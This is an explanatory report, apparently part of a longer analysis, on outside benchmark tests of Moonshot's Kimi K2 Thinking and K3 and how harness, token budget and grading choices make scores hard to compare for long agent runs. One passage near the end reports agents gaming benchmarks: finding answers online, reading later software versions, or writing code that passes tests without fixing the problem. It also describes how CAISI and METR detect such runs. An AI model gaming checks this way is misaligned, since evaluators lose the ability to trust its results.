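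Outsiders have tested K2 Thinking and its successors many times, but apparently never in this way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and Artificial Analysis ran the main tests of K2 Thinking. Li and colleagues keep a leaderboard for Tool Decathlon that includes several related models, and Artificial Analysis has tested K3 on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office tasks.

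| Outside test | Run length reported | Success reported |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, K2 Thinking | None | One score per benchmark |
| METR, K2 Thinking | None | By the time a human expert needs for the task |
| Artificial Analysis, K2 Thinking | Total tokens for ten benchmarks | One score per benchmark |
| Tool Decathlon leaderboard, V3.2 and others | Average turns per task | Tasks solved once and repeatedly |
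| AA-Briefcase, K3 | Average turns, tokens and minutes per task | Average scores |

The last two come closest because they give an average run length next to a score. But an average can't show whether the longest runs succeed.

### The US government's test of K2 Thinking

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and measured 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot, the model's developer, reports 71.3%. GPT-5 also scored much lower in CAISI's test than OpenAI had reported, so the gap alone doesn't show that Moonshot seriously overstated its result.

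| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 63.0 | −11.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3 | 56.2 | −15.1 |

If CAISI's set-up lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, it explains about 12 of the 15 points that K2 Thinking lost. The other three could be chance, since a score on about 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget.

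The set-up may affect some models more than others, though. For example, a harness that dropped earlier reasoning could hurt K2 Thinking more than a model trained to work without it. In its summary of the test, CAISI doesn't mention how its harness handled K2 Thinking's reasoning.

The gap was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where Artificial Analysis measured 22.3% and Moonshot reported 23.9%. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the SWE-bench scores differ mostly because each tester ran the tools differently.

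CAISI concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable model from a Chinese developer when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, which scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified. This is compatible with Moonshot's claim about long runs, because the coding and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied averaged only about 30 steps. This kind of test may therefore reveal little about a model's ability to keep going for 300 steps.

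### METR's time horizon

METR added K2 Thinking to its list of time horizons on 19 November 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 58 minutes for a 50% chance of success and 12 minutes for an 80% chance. Novita AI hosted the model, and a fault at the host could have lowered both figures.

The minutes measure how hard a task is by the time a human expert needs for it, and not how long the model can keep working. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

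The two estimates are enough to reconstruct the curve for K2 Thinking:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / 58)^0.88)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the predicted chance of success. The curve gives 35% for a two-hour task and 22% for a four-hour task.

This calculation doesn't use the number of calls. K2 Thinking might finish a 58-minute task in 15 calls or in 150. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

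A run of 300 web searches might not be a long task by METR's definition, which matters for Moonshot's claim. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, such as 1,000 separate mathematics problems or a search for a few facts in millions of words. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Moonshot's search tests are closer to the work METR excludes, and DeepSeek's model did better on BrowseComp when it could start over.

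The table compares K2 Thinking with other models on the same set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 27 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 21 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58 min | 12 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45 min | 7 min |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 32 min | 4 min |

K2 Thinking did better than the older open models, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on the same day, had a 50% time horizon three times as long.

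All these estimates are rough, because METR had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions from 14 samples, for example about open and closed models. It discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose original estimate of 59 minutes was almost the same as K2 Thinking's. Claude solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. A smooth curve can't fit both results well. K2 Thinking also failed METR's longest tasks almost every time, so the curve probably overstates its performance on them.

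METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January but didn't publish a new estimate for K2 Thinking. Its updates through May 2026 don't include any later Chinese model.

### A high rank and a record number of tokens

Artificial Analysis published a much more favourable result the day after K2 Thinking's release. It ranked the model second on its agentic index, behind GPT-5, mostly because of a score of 93% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, the highest it had measured there. But a simulated customer keeps replying in that test, so a high score isn't good evidence that a model can work alone for hundreds of calls. On Terminal-Bench Hard, where the model works on its own, K2 Thinking came sixth overall, though no open model did better.

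K2 Thinking used a record 140 million tokens on the ten benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about twice as many as GPT-5 and 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek's model. The tests cost $356 on Moonshot's standard server, which generated about 8 tokens a second, and $1,172 on its faster server.

Most of these tokens probably came from long reasoning on single questions, because only two of the ten benchmarks test agents. The bill also supports this, since 140 million output tokens at $2.50 per million cost $350, which leaves almost nothing for input. In long runs, input makes up most of the cost because the model rereads its history at every step. In the example with 850 tokens per step, a 200-step run writes 70,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents, and reads about 17 million, which would cost about $10 before any discount for repeated text.

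K2 Thinking did worse in a much smaller test by Quesma, which ran it 69 times on 23 programming tasks, many of them about tracing requests through distributed software. The model solved one of the tasks on every attempt and failed at least nine others every time. The runs lasted 21 minutes on average and cost about 13 cents each. The tasks may just be hard, but the result shows how much a model's standing depends on the choice of test.

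### Tool Decathlon and MCPMark

DeepSeek, a competitor, published K2 Thinking's scores on these two benchmarks in its report on V3.2, along with scores for M2 and its own model.

| Model | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark | DeepSeek's relation to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.2 | 38.0 | Developer |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17.6 | 20.4 | Competitor |
| MiniMax-M2 | 16.0 | 24.4 | Competitor |

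Wu et al. and Li et al. both check results with scripts, so DeepSeek had little opportunity to favour its own model in the scoring. But it had more reason to find the best settings for V3.2 than for rival models.

Of these figures, M2's 16.0 most needs an independent check. Li and colleagues list 40.7 for M2.1, which MiniMax released about two months after M2. Further training may explain the whole improvement, but so might the harness in DeepSeek's test, if it dropped M2's reasoning. A March 2026 copy of the leaderboard has no entry for M2 or K2 Thinking, so it can't show which explanation is right.

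The leaderboard does show how several related models behave over three attempts at each task. All the columns except the first are percentages.

| Model | Average turns | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 34.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 17.8 | 40.7 | 51.9 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5 | 16.5 | 39.2 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
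| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 43.7 | 35.2 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.2 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 14.8 |

V3.2 took about two and a half times as many turns as M2.1 and solved fewer tasks per attempt. It could solve about as many of the 108 tasks (59 at least once, compared with 56 for M2.1), but much less reliably (18 all three times, compared with 30). This fits DeepSeek's observation that V3.2 often checked its work too many times. The leaderboard's 35.2 matches the score DeepSeek reports, so it may come from the same runs.

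K2.5 averaged only 17 turns on Tool Decathlon. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim that the model can make up to 1,500 calls with sub-agents, because the tasks don't need that many. For the same reason, Tool Decathlon is a weak test of runs of 200 to 300 calls. MCPMark can't test them properly either, since its harness stops every run at 100 steps.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4

CAISI describes its 2026 test of GLM-5.2 in more detail than its test of K2 Thinking. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ran both models on its own servers, so outside hosting couldn't affect the results. For GLM-5.2, it followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the one that keeps earlier reasoning. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores on two question-answering tests to check its set-up for errors.

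| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

PortBench is CAISI's private test, in which the model rewrites a command-line program in another language and hidden tests check the new version. The two open models trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 to 7 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 34 to 36 on PortBench.

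One possible reason is that developers train their models on thousands of GitHub repairs much like those in SWE-bench, while PortBench is unpublished. Another is that rebuilding a whole program takes more sustained work than repairing one fault. The scores can't separate the two explanations, but the second would matter a great deal for claims about long runs. CAISI could test the second explanation by comparing the lengths of the runs.

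CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In security tests, GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at its release but was well behind the best closed models.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. V4-Pro scores 149.7 (interval 146.9 to 156.9) and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 154.7 (interval 152.2 to 161.4). The intervals overlap, so their order isn't certain. Neither this index nor CAISI's overall rating measures how long a model can keep working.

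### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

AA-Briefcase is the most informative outside test of long runs, and Artificial Analysis keeps all its tasks private. The model being tested works through large collections of files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and designs. K3 came second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Average turns per task | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 51% |
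| Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 41.8% |

K3's runs had about 50% more turns than those of its predecessor, K2.6, which averaged 54. K3 also produced 120,000 output tokens per task, compared with 42,000 for K2.6. It took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, partly because Moonshot's server was slow.

The costs look like those of long runs. An average task cost $10.57. At $15 per million tokens, K3's output accounts for only $1.80 of that, so most of the rest must be input.

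K3's runs averaged 83 turns, so some probably went well past 100. Artificial Analysis published only the averages, without the breakdown of scores by number of turns that would show how those longer runs ended.

K3 also did well in the company's other agent tests. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 took first place on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows, with 53%. On a test of factual knowledge, K3 scored 46% for accuracy, up from K2.6's 33%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. The higher hallucination rate could be a problem in long runs, where mistakes carry over into later steps.

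K3 looks weaker when it has to succeed every time. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, gave models 834 private business tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model completed it in all five attempts. K3 ranked 19th of 40, below GLM-5.2, although it was fourth on Artificial Analysis's agentic index. Toloka says K3 often solves a task once and then fails it on the next try, which lowers its score under this rule. A model with an 80% chance on every task would complete only 33% of them five times in a row (0.8⁵), while a model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 60%, despite its lower average.

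In *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, another data company, an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. K3 scored 0%, GLM-5.3 0.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 1.2%, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 10.8%. A model that meets half the criteria on a typical task, as K3 did on AA-Briefcase, could easily score zero under this rule.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government report, places K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models.

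Few outside results exist yet for K3.1 Pro because its weights came out only in November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The model's thirteenth place on Agent Arena is more relevant to long tasks because it comes from real sessions, but the ranking doesn't include the number of calls in those sessions.

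### What makes the scores hard to compare

The harness often differs between tests. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's own results for K3 come from Kimi Code, Claude Code or Codex, depending on the benchmark. Two harnesses gave K3 almost the same score on DeepSWE, but CAISI's lower results for both GPT-5 and K2 Thinking suggest that the choice of harness can matter a lot.

Reasoning effort can matter even more. ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, found that K3 scored 12.4% on its second benchmark at low effort and 60.4% at maximum effort. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, all of K3's benchmark scores come from maximum effort, and those runs typically use many more tokens than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. Users who choose a cheaper setting can therefore expect weaker performance than those scores suggest.

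Limits on tokens can also decide how long a run lasts. For its coding and security tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured each run in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts the history again each time the model reads it. On SWE-bench Verified, a run could use 500,000 weighted tokens. In the example with 850 tokens per step, that budget lasts for about 210 steps, and rereading the history uses about three quarters of it. Doubling the budget, as CAISI did for PortBench, extends the run only to about 310 steps, because the number of tokens reread grows with the square of the run's length. Such a budget is a sensible way to compare models at similar cost, but it would cut short many of the runs needed to test Moonshot's claim. One of CAISI's security benchmarks instead allowed 300 messages per task, though its scores don't show how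 success varied with the number of messages.

Agents can also score points without doing the work. CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its older tests and had people confirm the successful cases. Some agents had found solutions online or read a later version of the software they were supposed to repair. Others had written code that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common. These results don't include K2 Thinking.

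METR also looks for such runs with language models and keyword searches. Several people review the suspicious ones before METR corrects the scores. A tester who skips this step may report a higher score for the same behaviour. Cutting off internet access prevents some of the cheating, but benchmarks such as BrowseComp need the web.

AA-Briefcase, PortBench and the Toloka tasks are private, which makes leaks less likely but also keeps outsiders from checking them for mistakes. This matters because a faulty task lowers every model's score and may lower some more than others.

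The choice of judge matters most when the result is a document. Li and colleagues prefer scripts to language models as judges because a script applies the same rule every time. A script can check a grade in a database, but it can't easily decide whether a report is well argued. Even a small error rate in such judgments could change a ranking. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of one model's failed attempts on a test as hard as Surge AI's, a true score of 0.4% would become 2.4%, twice DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score.

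The choice of benchmarks can also change how far behind K3 appears. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates that K3 was about one and a half months behind the American models on Artificial Analysis's index, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index. According to scaling01, none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 tests long contexts. Such tests would have been useful because K3 depends on a million-token window in long runs.

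### Success by number of calls

No outside tester seems to have published K2 Thinking's success rate by number of calls, or any success rate for its runs of 200 to 300 calls. Studies of other models have compared the lengths of successful and failed runs, but most of those runs had fewer than 50 steps, and the highest averages were under 130 calls.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. METR publishes its raw results, including token use, so anyone could check how K2 Thinking's success varied with the number of tokens in a run. Token counts are a poor substitute for call counts, since one long piece of reasoning can use as many tokens as 50 short steps. CAISI has kept logs of its agent tests and has a tool for searching them. Artificial Analysis must have counted the turns in each AA-Briefcase run to calculate its averages.

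The test would need about 100 runs of 200 to 300 calls to measure the success rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. If 8% of all runs were that long, as in the invented example of two models with the same BrowseComp score, getting 100 of them would take about 1,250 runs in total. METR already does around 1,000 runs for each model it measures, but it would need tasks that take more calls.
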